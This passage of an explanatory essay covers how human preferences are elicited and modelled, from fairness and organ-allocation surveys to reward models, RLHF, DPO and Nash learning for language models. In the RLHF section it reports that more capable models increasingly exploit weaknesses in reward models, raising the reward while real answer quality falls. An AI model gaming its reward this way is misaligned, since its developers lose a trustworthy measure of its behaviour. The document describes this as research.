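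The gap was widest for juvenile misdemeanours, at 1.6 points. In the fitted model, that moves the baseline respondent from 3.4 ("unfair") to 5.0 ("fair"). Some of the gap may come from how people use the scale, since the largest gaps are near the middle, where ratings have the most room to move. The survey had no questions about the eight properties, so it can't show whether conservatives and liberals hold different beliefs about the facts. Even if it had shown a difference, ideology might be the cause, since Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto propose in *What is right is right* that ideology shapes what people take the facts to be.

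Personal experience produced a different pattern. The 15 percent of respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. Their ratings of the other six facts showed no clear difference, so a general habit of giving low ratings wouldn't explain the pattern. Comparisons between juvenile and adult records might well have revealed this disagreement, but they would have missed most of the political disagreement.

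Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, let people set their own limits instead of imposing a common threshold. In the sessions they analysed, 26 people without AI training assessed a program that rates applicants' credit. Participants chose which characteristics to protect, picked or invented a definition of fairness for each, and said how far the results could depart from it. For definitions they had invented, the tolerated departure ranged from 0.5 to 40 percent. Twenty of the 26 used different definitions for different characteristics, and nobody chose demographic parity, the clear winner in Srivastava's experiment. Ten changed their priorities during the session, so asking them only once would have recorded a ranking they later revised.

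The sample is too small and too young to represent the public, but the study shows how differently people can understand a question about fairness. Luo and colleagues excluded four other participants because they kept judging which information the program should use rather than whether its results were fair, as the task required.

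## Reward models for language models

Eight kinds of patient can each have their own number, but a language model can answer a single request in more ways than anyone could list. Developers therefore fit a function that takes any prompt and any answer and returns a utility, which they call the reward. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same. A rater who sees answers y and y′ to prompt x chooses y with probability

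σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function.

### From eight numbers to a network

The reward function is usually a modified language model. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions and add a layer that outputs a single number, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes. A language model converts text into a long list of numbers before it produces any words, and the added layer takes a weighted sum of that list. The reward is therefore an attribute-based utility, like the one with weights for age, drinking and cancer. The kidney researchers chose their three attributes from a survey, but training a reward model adjusts the attributes as well as the weights. This means developers don't have to decide in advance whether politeness should count, but they can't easily find out afterwards whether it did.

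Developers train the network by minimising a loss. For a comparison in which the rater chose answer y_w over answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, so minimising the total loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the raters' choices.

Suppose the network gives the chosen answer a reward of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The slope of the loss is −0.31 for the chosen answer's reward and +0.31 for the rejected one's, so a training step raises the first reward and lowers the second. If the rater had picked the other, less likely answer, the loss would have been 1.17 and the slopes would have been more than twice as steep, at 0.69. A training step changes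 weights that are used to score all answers, so it also changes the rewards of similar answers.

Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes no prediction. The comparisons can't show whether an answer with a reward of 2 is better than an answer to a different prompt with a reward of 1, or whether either is good enough to use. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists the lack of a trustworthy threshold among the main weaknesses of such models. Ratings of bail information avoided this problem because respondents could reject everything on the list.

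The survey collected 289 judgments on every pair of patients, but reward-model data typically contain only one judgment per pair, and a language model may never write either response again. There is no observed share to match, such as 70 percent, so the network has to estimate from similar pairs how often people would choose each response. It can also overfit. If each response appears in only one pair, a flexible enough network can push the training loss towards zero by scoring every chosen response far above its rival, even where the rater clicked the wrong button. Held-out accuracy is therefore a much better guide than the training loss.

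### Maximising the reward

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, trace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to two papers. Christiano and colleagues introduced learning from human preferences in 2017, using people's choices between short clips of simulated robots and video games. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to a language model, InstructGPT, in 2022. In their procedure, which became standard, developers train the language model on good example answers, fit a reward model to comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make high-reward answers more probable.

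The last stage looks for the language model π with the highest

average reward − β × (KL divergence of π from π_ref).

Here π_ref is the model before this stage, and β sets how heavily the formula penalises moving away from it. The best possible π has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Suppose the original model gave the answers with rewards 1.2 and 0.4 equally often and never gave any others. With β = 1, the trained model gives the better one 69 percent of the time, just as often as raters would choose it. With β = 0.1, it gives the better one 99.97 percent of the time.

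In the kidney simulations, the researchers could replace the scores with evenly spaced weights and match nearly the same patients. With language models, the size of every gap between rewards matters, because the gap appears in an exponent, along with any error in it. Suppose all answers to a prompt should get the same reward, but the network overrates one by 1 point, and the original model gives that answer once in a thousand tries. With β = 0.1, training raises the answer's odds by a factor of about 22,000, and it makes up 96 percent of the trained model's answers. Held-out accuracy would barely change because of the error, since the answer would appear in only about one comparison in 500.

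Raheja and Pochhi describe the usual pattern, in which the reward keeps rising as training moves the language model further from where it started, while the real quality of its answers rises and then falls. The problem seems to get worse as language models become more capable. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, notes that larger models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when it is smaller or less capable than they are.

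### Direct preference optimization

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without a separate reward model, which they called direct preference optimization (DPO). They started from the formula for the best possible π and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

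−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

This expression contains only probabilities that the two language models assign to the answers, which a computer can calculate directly. An answer's reward now measures how much more probable training has made it. With β = 0.1, for instance, a predicted choice probability of 0.69 means training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one by about 3,000.

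DPO takes less memory than RLHF and doesn't require the language model to generate answers during training. Like RLHF, it assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so any mismatch between the formula and raters' actual choices affects both methods.

Under DPO, a model can also count as optimal even if it often gives an answer that nobody has judged. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, there are three possible answers. The original model never gives the third, and the data show only that raters prefer the first to the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum once the second answer has zero probability, however the remaining probability is split between the first and the third. RLHF avoids this problem because its penalty for giving an answer that the original model never gives is infinite. In one test that Zeng and colleagues cite, the RLHF model had a moderate lead,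 as judged by another language model. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's answers in 42 percent of cases and the DPO model's in 30 percent, with 28 percent ties.

### What people still compare

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically. Zeng and colleagues describe a system that gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1.5 for a partly wrong one and −2 for a missing or unreadable one, and adds or subtracts 1 point for the format. Such checks don't cover everything that makes an answer good. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, purely on rules of this kind, and it mixed languages in its answers. For the released model, R1, the company added later stages that used example answers and preferences.

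Many developers use rubrics where no automatic check exists. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges a response against each one, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. The model's accuracy as a judge therefore limits the quality of the reward.

Developers often use human choices to train the reward model that judges a language model's answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an NVIDIA report, describes a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its reasoning about two answers before it scores and ranks them. NVIDIA trained it to reproduce preferences from two collections of human judgments, along with some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this data and has the judge compare every pair of sampled answers. Sixteen answers to one prompt would make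 120 pairs, too many to pay people to compare. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that by October of that year NVIDIA was adding newly collected preference data and averaging the judge's scores on separate criteria.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output a single number. Instead, the language model itself judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge, with only a minimal set of human annotations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, but gives no figures for how much the training relies on it. The training's stated aim is behaviour that fits the values in a written constitution, so workers' preferences are not the only standard.

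*Nemotron 3 Nano* cites research showing that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models. The benchmark results in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* are more mixed. A Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek averaged 68.6 across four benchmarks and a generative model of the same size averaged 69.9, but the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on two of the four. These benchmarks measure how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, but not how well it resists exploitation by a language model trained against it, which is the main advantage NVIDIA hopes for.

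A language model judge that writes out its reasoning can reach the correct verdict for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. Typically, 20 to 30 percent of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, with 26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a judge can often be right by chance, and training that rewards only the verdict reinforces those lucky results. Also rewarding agreement with the human critiques improved the judges' accuracy. However, another language model measured the agreement, so some of the "flawed" critiques may have contained valid points that the human critic left out. The result is still a good reason to ask raters why they chose an answer.

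### What a misspecified fit recovers

Training returns a reward function even if raters don't choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what that function then represents. They begin with the data instead of a theory of how people choose. Each data point consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. If P(x, y, y′) is the frequency of data points in which y beat y′, then y's share of wins against y′ is

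P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

These shares, one for each prompt and pair of answers, are all the information about preferences that the data contain. A Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce them exactly if and only if some positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair in the data. In other words, the odds for each pair must be a ratio of two numbers, one for each answer. The reward is then the logarithm of h. For a fixed prompt, this is equivalent to the cycle condition.

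The condition is guaranteed to hold if a developer has a strong model write all the "preferred" answers and a weak model write all the "rejected" ones, independently of each other. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between the strong model's probability of giving it and the weak model's. If the strong model writes a short answer 60 percent of the time and the weak one 20 percent, short answers get a reward of ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10, and long answers get ln(0.4/0.8), or −0.69. The fitted model predicts that short answers beat long ones 86 percent of the time, which matches the data exactly. But nobody has compared a short answer with a long one. The reward only measures how much more often the strong model writes an answer than the weak one does, so the perfect fit is no evidence that people prefer short answers.

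Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking whether preferred and rejected answers are independent, and warn that the Bradley-Terry formula may not fit if, for example, someone produced the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. But the check can wrongly suggest a poor fit. If raters always see two different answers, the winner cannot also be the loser, so the two are not independent even when raters follow the formula exactly. This is consistent with Pukdee and colleagues' theorem, which states only that whenever a Bradley-Terry reward fits, some way of generating the data with independent preferred and rejected answers would produce the same shares.

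If no reward fits exactly, training finds the closest one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected loss is a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true shares and the predicted probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit was 50 percent for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, the same as for a coin toss, and more data won't lower it.

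Now suppose that 80 percent of the comparisons are between A and B, with 10 percent for each of the other pairs. People's preferences are the same as before, but the best fit changes:

| Pair | True share | Best fit, equal numbers | Best fit, mostly A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% | 42% |

The fitted model now ranks A first, C second and B last, but this order depends entirely on which comparison the developers asked for most often. If most comparisons had been between B and C, the model would have ranked B first.

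Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data. They started with preferences that followed the Bradley-Terry formula, then altered them so that they no longer followed it but the closest Bradley-Terry model stayed the same. With about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted rewards came close to that model's rewards in both cases. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 points for the altered ones. The large sample removed much of the error due to chance, but not the error from fitting the formula to preferences that didn't follow it.

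The weighting causes a further problem for language models, because reinforcement learning changes which answers the model gives. A reward function that is the best compromise for the answers in the training data may be a poor one for the answers the model gives later.

### Margin and connectivity

Even if the formula is right, a limited number of comparisons may not be enough to rank answers correctly. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that help. One is a large margin, which is the gap between two answers' true rewards. An error of 0.5 in the estimated gap can't reverse the order of two answers whose true rewards are 2 apart, but it can if they are 0.3 apart.

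Connectivity measures how much developers can learn from the compared pairs about the answers they want to score. For any two reward functions that the network could represent, one can divide how much they differ on the compared pairs by how much they differ on the answers of interest. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all such pairs of functions. If it is close to zero, two functions can fit the comparisons almost equally well and still rank the answers of interest very differently.

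When a model gives each option a separate number, as in the kidney study, connectivity is zero if the comparisons fall into unconnected groups. When a model uses a weighted sum of attributes, connectivity is low if some attribute hardly varies within the compared pairs. For example, if the two answers in each pair are always about equally long, the data contain almost no information about the weight on length. The fitted weight could then be far too high, and reinforcement learning would make the answers longer and longer.

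To see whether these properties matter in practice, Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public data set. They tested all four on comparisons from one of these data sets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
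| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two data sets have low connectivity because they focus on safety, while the test covers general requests. SHP has smaller margins than either of them but gives better accuracy. UltraFeedback does best, with the largest margins and fairly high connectivity. It also has the advantage of coming from the same source as the test.

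Four data sets can't establish much about two properties, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF despite being lower on both. The margins in the table were also calculated from the fitted rewards, since nobody knows the true ones, and the correct answers for the test came from another reward model. But connectivity is practical to use because developers can calculate it without knowing the true rewards.

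### Dropping the single number

In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, the network gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale instead of a single reward. The model's probability that one answer beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. If some people love an answer and others hate it, its rating probabilities can peak at both ends of the scale, whereas the Bradley-Terry model assumes the same shape of noise for every answer. If some of the data also have labels such as "good" or "bad", the ratings can reflect absolute quality.

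This kind of model can represent some cycles. Suppose that A's rating is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 5/9, or 56 percent. But with three independent ratings, these probabilities can't all exceed about 62 percent, so the model still can't represent the 70 percent cycle. The best version of the model averaged 74.2 on the four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model. The two models also differ in size and in the language model they started from, so the method may not account for the whole gap.

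Nash learning from human feedback drops the assumption that each answer has a value of its own. Zeng and colleagues motivate it with an example of three people. One ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the pooled preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

The method first trains a network that takes a prompt and two answers and outputs the probability that people choose the first. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the actual choice, but the network doesn't have to calculate that probability from two separate rewards. Because there are no rewards to maximise, the second stage looks for a Nash equilibrium, here a language model whose answers would win at least half the time against any other model's. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps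 the model close to the original.

Suppose the original model gives A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each, and people's choices follow the 70 percent loop. A Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives all three answers the same reward, so RLHF leaves the model unchanged. A model that always answers C would beat it 64 percent of the time. Without the penalty, the Nash equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, and no other model can beat it more than half the time.

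In an experiment that Zeng and colleagues cite, a model trained this way to summarise text won 59.8 percent of comparisons with the same model trained by RLHF. The optimisation problem is harder, however, because the language model has to improve against an opponent that is also improving, and careless updates can prevent the two from converging. The method also doesn't assign a reward to an answer on its own, so developers can only say how it would compare with another answer.

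Generative judges that read two answers together are preference models of this kind, because their verdicts don't have to fit a single scale. But standard reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, so developers have to convert the verdicts into scores. If they average each answer's results against all the others, the three answers in the 70 percent loop get equal scores, as in the Bradley-Terry fit. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a method that needs fewer comparisons, in which the judge compares every answer with one fixed answer from another model, Gemma 4. This always produces a ranking, but it can't reveal a cycle, because the judge never compares the model's own answers with each other.

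## Choosing which comparisons to ask

The kidney researchers could ask everyone about every pair because they had only eight kinds of patient. Most problems are larger. Twenty-five hospital policies make 300 pairs. If policies differ on six outcomes, and each outcome has ten levels, there are a million possible policies and about 500 billion pairs. Someone who answers 40 questions will see almost none of them. An attribute-based utility can predict the other choices, but the researchers have to choose the 40 questions well.

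Adaptive elicitation means choosing each question based on the person's earlier answers. Srivastava and colleagues used it to choose among four fixed definitions of fairness. The studies below use it to estimate the weights, each of which can take any value, in an attribute-based utility.

Assuming that utility is a weighted sum of outcomes greatly reduces the number of questions needed. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove that when the only assumption is that utility rises as an outcome improves, finding the best option for just two people can take a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. With a weighted sum, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes, and halving the permitted error adds only a few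 more.

### Three questions about two outcomes

Suppose someone judges policies for allocating donated hearts by two outcomes: the years of life gained per heart, and the percentage of disadvantaged patients who get a transplant. Put both on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means 20 years or 100 percent. Let w be the person's weight on life-years, which leaves 1 − w for the other outcome. If policy A is ahead by a on life-years and policy B is ahead by b on transplants for disadvantaged patients, the person prefers A when

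w × a > (1 − w) × b, which means w > b / (a + b).

Every question therefore has a tipping point, and the answer shows which side of it the person's weight is on. At the start, w could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Question | A's lead | B's lead | Tipping point | Choice | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 10 points | 0.5 | A | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 year | 15 points | 0.75 | B | 0.5 to 0.75 |
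| 3 | 3 years | 25 points | 0.625 | A | 0.625 to 0.75 |

After three answers, we know this person values one extra year per heart at between 8.3 and 15 percentage points on the other outcome. Each question halved the range because its tipping point was in the middle of what was left. Ten such questions would leave about a thousandth of the original range, while ten questions with random tipping points would leave about a sixth on average. The researcher could often work out the answer to a random question from earlier answers. After question 1, for example, offering 2 years against 1 percentage point would reveal nothing new, because the 2 years score higher under every remaining weight.

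The most informative questions for the researcher tend to be hard for the respondent. The slides for *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* measure the information in an answer as p(1 − p) multiplied by a term that grows with how much the options differ. The first factor is largest when p is 0.5, which is also when people's answers are least reliable. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) treats this unreliability as a basic weakness of ambiguous comparisons and looks for informative questions that people can still answer with confidence.

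Larger differences between the options make slips less likely. For someone with a weight of 0.6, the two policies in question 1 differ in utility by only 0.02. If both leads were four times as large, the utilities would differ by 0.08, and the tipping point would still be 0.5.

A mistaken early answer can make the later questions useless. If someone whose weight is 0.4 accidentally picks A in question 1, the method discards their true weight and uses the remaining questions to search the wrong half. To reduce this risk, researchers can discard a weight only when it contradicts an answer by more than some margin. With a margin of 0.01, question 1 would leave the weights from 0.45 to 1. This makes the search somewhat slower and protects only against small errors.

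### Cutting planes and sieving

Zilberstein and colleagues used six outcomes. The six weights add up to 1, so only five can vary freely, and the range of possible weights becomes a five-dimensional region. Each answer makes a flat cut through the region and rules out one side. Shrinking the region to a twentieth of its width in all five directions reduces its volume by a factor of 20⁵, or 3.2 million, which takes at least 22 halvings.

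Their program starts with a cutting-plane method. It finds the centre of the remaining region, which is the point where the product of the distances to all the boundaries is largest. Before the person answers any questions, this point gives each outcome a weight of one sixth. The program then estimates the direction in which the region is longest and constructs two imaginary policies that would tie at the centre but differ along that direction. Either answer cuts the region through its centre. The program then finds the new centre and repeats these steps.

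This works well in practice but can stall when the researchers want very precise weights, and nobody can say in advance how many questions it will need. The second method, sieving, has a known limit on the expected number of questions. It relies on the fact that if we scale every policy's list of outcomes to length 1, a person's favourite policy is the one whose outcomes are in the same proportions as their weights. Finding the favourite therefore reveals the weights.

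Sieving starts with a large set of imaginary policies, draws a small random sample and asks the person enough questions to rank it. The program then works out which other policies can't be the favourite. For example, if someone prefers 2 more years to 10 more percentage points, a weighted sum implies that they also prefer 4 years to 20 points, so the program doesn't need to ask. Each round removes at least half of the remaining policies on average. The hybrid method asks up to 30 cutting-plane questions first. It then sieves, and also discards any policy that couldn't beat the current favourite under any weights consistent with the earlier answers.

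In simulations with 20 random sets of weights, random questions failed to reach the target accuracy within 250 questions. Sieving alone needed more than 100 questions when the target was strict, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. The hybrid needed fewer than either, and about as many as a method from *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024). With noisy answers, the hybrid's error was 30 percent lower than that method's. But the noise was mild, because the simulated people made mistakes only when two policies were nearly equal in utility, while real people also misread questions and lose interest.

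Ge and colleagues also show why choosing the questions matters. Researchers who can't choose the comparisons can often learn to predict answers to similar ones, but for many distributions of questions they can't recover the weights, even if every answer is free of error. The heart study needed the weights because its next step was to design policies unlike any that respondents had compared.

### The heart-transplant study

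The six outcomes were the life-years gained per donated heart, the survival rate on the waiting list, the share of patients who get a transplant within a year, the transplant rates for socio-economically and for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance hearts travel. Biologically disadvantaged patients are hard to match because of their blood type or antibodies. In one question, policy B would mean 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than policy A, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. The policies also differed on the other four outcomes. Respondents could choose either policy or answer "too close to call".

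Twenty-six people from academic communities, 14 of them with doctorates, completed the survey. The program needed an average of 39.8 questions per person, and between 17 and 74 for each. Another 22 people, 46 percent of everyone who started, gave up after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers excluded them. People who found the questions confusing, or who disliked reducing transplants to six numbers, were probably more likely to quit, so the results may overstate how well the method works for people in general.

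Each respondent then answered ten random validation questions, which the program had not used to estimate their weights. The researchers also counted how many of these answers the model predicted correctly within some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, for instance, a prediction counts as correct even if the model rates the rejected policy higher by up to 0.1.

| Tolerance | All answers | Without "too close to call" |
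|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

Zilberstein and colleagues say that the model agrees nearly perfectly with people's decisions at the largest tolerance, 0.1, but this tolerance is generous. For someone with the average weight on life-years, it equals about 4.6 years of life per heart. If the validation questions were spread evenly over the possible policies, close to half of them would have a predicted difference below 0.1 for a typical respondent, and someone who answered by tossing a coin would score over 70 percent. The 80 percent agreement without tolerance is a better guide to how often the model predicts a clear choice.

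The table also gives some evidence about whether a weighted sum can describe people's values. The researchers proved that the method finds the weights to within 0.05 for a person who follows a weighted sum without mistakes. Such a person could contradict the fitted weights only where the predicted difference was below about 0.07. Yet about 6 percent of clear choices contradicted the model by more than 0.1. The people who made these choices either made mistakes or had values that no weighted sum can express. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations because it didn't repeat any questions.

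"Too close to call" answers may have caused some of the error. During the cutting-plane stage, the program treated them as a difference of at most 0.01 between the two policies, or less than half a year of life per heart at the average weight. This removed almost the whole region in one step and helped the survey finish quickly. But if a respondent gave this answer about policies that differed by 0.05, the program would have eliminated the respondent's true weights.

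The researchers tested whether language models could predict people's answers better than the weighted sum by reading their reasons. For the thirteen respondents who had explained at least one answer, the weighted sum predicted 82.3 percent of the validation answers correctly. The language models saw the same people's earlier answers and explanations. The best result was 79.2 percent, from GPT-6 Luna when it also had the fitted weights. Without the weights, it scored 73.1 percent. The weighted sum's lead over the best result is only four answers out of 130, so it doesn't show that the weighted sum is better. But the results suggest that the explanations contained little that these models could use to improve on it.

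### From weights to a policy

Averaged across respondents, the weights were 0.37 for life-years gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and 0.12 or less for each of the other four outcomes. The researchers trained a neural network on records from January to March 2019 to allocate hearts in a way that maximised the resulting utility. They then tested it in a simulation of the rest of that year.

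| | Current US policy | Most life-years first | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the best possible utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The optimised policy reached 0.95 of the best possible utility, which is what a planner who knew every future donor and patient could have achieved. The current policy reached 0.66. Both scores are measured with the utility elicited in the survey, so the 0.95 shows only that the network maximises that utility well. It could be just as high if the survey had measured people's values wrongly. The current policy scores badly partly because nobody designed it to maximise this formula.

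The survey also contributed less to the result than the headline figures suggest. The simple rule in the middle column gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life-years. It ignores the other five outcomes and needs no survey, yet it achieves about nine-tenths of the improvement over the current policy. The optimised policy does better than the current one on every outcome except distance, so it would also score higher if all six weights were equal. The elicited weights matter more for the choice between the two new policies. Compared with the simple rule, the optimised policy gains about a tenth of a life-year less per heart but gives transplants to noticeably more patients who are disadvantaged.

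### Comparing patients or comparing outcomes

Zilberstein and colleagues object to asking which of two patients should get an organ, as Freedman and colleagues did in their kidney study. They argue that such questions confuse means with ends, because choosing a patient is the allocation system's way of achieving the results people ultimately care about, such as how many patients survive. On this view, the public should say which results it wants, and a computer should work out which patients to choose. John Dickerson, who co-wrote the kidney study, helped introduce this distinction for kidney exchange in 2015, although not for surveys.

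The objection is strongest where the effects of a rule are hard to foresee. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, report that after a 2018 rule gave high priority to patients with a certain kind of heart pump, the share of patients with the pump rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent. They argue that doctors were using it partly to move their patients up the list. Someone comparing a patient who has a pump with one who doesn't can't be expected to predict this. But the simulation in the heart study may miss such effects too, because it replays historical records, which don't show how hospitals would respond to a new policy.

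Another way to ask about means is to compare the attributes themselves. When the US redesigned its allocation of lungs, participants saw pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance, and said which was more important if all else was equal. An answer is hard to interpret without knowing how many miles are at stake. The two-outcome example avoids this problem by stating the size of each difference.

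But people may also care about how a system treats individuals, whatever the overall results. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out that a utility for individual cases can include facts that don't affect future consequences, such as a patient's past crimes. Some respondents in the kidney study may have thought that heavy drinkers deserved a kidney less, a view that none of the six outcomes in the heart study would capture. A designer might think this view should have no influence, but a designer who leaves it out of the survey makes that decision without asking anyone.

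Averages can also hide differences that people would notice in individual cases. A policy under which every recipient gains ten years has the same average as one under which half gain twenty and half gain nothing. A respondent who sees only the average can't object to the unequal gains under the second policy.

The best kind of question depends partly on the decision the answers will inform. Asking which patient should come first suits a program that only breaks ties, as in the kidney study. Comparisons between patients don't show how people would trade one result against another, which a designer needs to know when rewriting the whole allocation system.

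### A test on COVID-19 triage

The heart study compared its method with random questions only in simulation, but Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) made the comparison with real people in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. They used British data from spring and summer 2020 to simulate 25 policies for deciding which COVID-19 patients should get scarce critical-care beds. Participants compared the policies on life-years saved, and on survival and access to beds for each age group. Every option came from a simulated policy, so participants didn't have to judge combinations of results that no hospital could achieve.

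Their robust method is designed to find a good recommendation rather than precise weights. For each question, it assumes the least helpful answer and the least favourable weights that fit all the answers. It then selects the question that guarantees the highest utility for the recommended policy in this worst case. The researchers calculated in advance the next question for all 29,523 possible sequences of up to nine answers, so participants never had to wait.

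Each of the 193 participants in the final sample answered ten robust questions and ten random ones, in either order, with three unrelated puzzles between the two sets. The program then recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and the participant chose between the two recommendations. This is a better test than the one in the heart study because the participant's own choice determines which method did better.

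The robust method's reported advantage of 21 percent is a difference in percentage points. Of the 155 people who preferred one recommendation, 94 (61 percent) chose the robust method's and 61 (39 percent) chose the one from random questions. The other 38 were indifferent, in some cases because both methods had recommended the same policy. The choice of questions made a difference even though ten questions are very few for a model with 16 weights. Participants took 6.5 minutes on average for all 21 comparisons and the puzzles, and each comparison involved 14 results per policy, so many of them probably looked at only a few of the numbers.

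### When adaptive questions fail

An adaptive method uses its current model of the person to choose the next question, so a bad model leads to badly chosen questions as well as bad estimates. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who violated the usual assumptions and compared two adaptive methods with random questions. One method asks about the pair of options that its current weights score most nearly equal. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks its uncertainty about the weights and picks the question whose answer should reduce that uncertainty most. When people had stable linear preferences and made no errors, both methods beat random questions.

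The adaptive methods' advantage over random questions shrank or disappeared when the model had the wrong form. Some simulated people used a decision tree, with rules such as giving priority to anyone over 50 regardless of exact age, while the program fitted a weighted sum. With few attributes, the adaptive methods did no better than random questions in these cases, and sometimes did worse. They handled small departures from the weighted sum, such as a few attributes whose effects depended on each other. Missing attributes also reduced their advantage. A misspecified model's best fit depends on which pairs people compare, as in the example where A, B and C beat each other in a circle. Random questions give a fair sample of the pairs, but adaptive questions concentrate on pairs that seem informative under the wrong model.

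Changing preferences hurt the adaptive methods most. In one simulation, people switched to entirely new weights partway through a 50-question survey. With five attributes, the Bayesian method was again doing better than random questions within 20 questions of the switch, but with ten attributes, both adaptive methods did about as well as random questions or worse for the rest of the survey. People often work out what they think while answering, so early answers may not reflect the view they settle on. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving them less weight, but this requires knowing roughly when people's views settle.

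The effect of noise depended on its source. If people had fixed weights but made random errors, mostly on close comparisons, the Bayesian method kept its advantage even when errors were frequent, but the method that looks for near-ties lost its advantage as the noise increased. If the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, neither method did clearly better than random questions at nearly all noise levels. Noise that was strong at first and then faded was less of a problem, and if it affected only the answers, both adaptive methods still did much better than random questions.

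These were simulations, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. An easy precaution is to include some randomly chosen questions in every adaptive survey, as the heart study did with its ten validation questions. The answers to these random questions can reveal a poor fit that the adaptive questions would miss.

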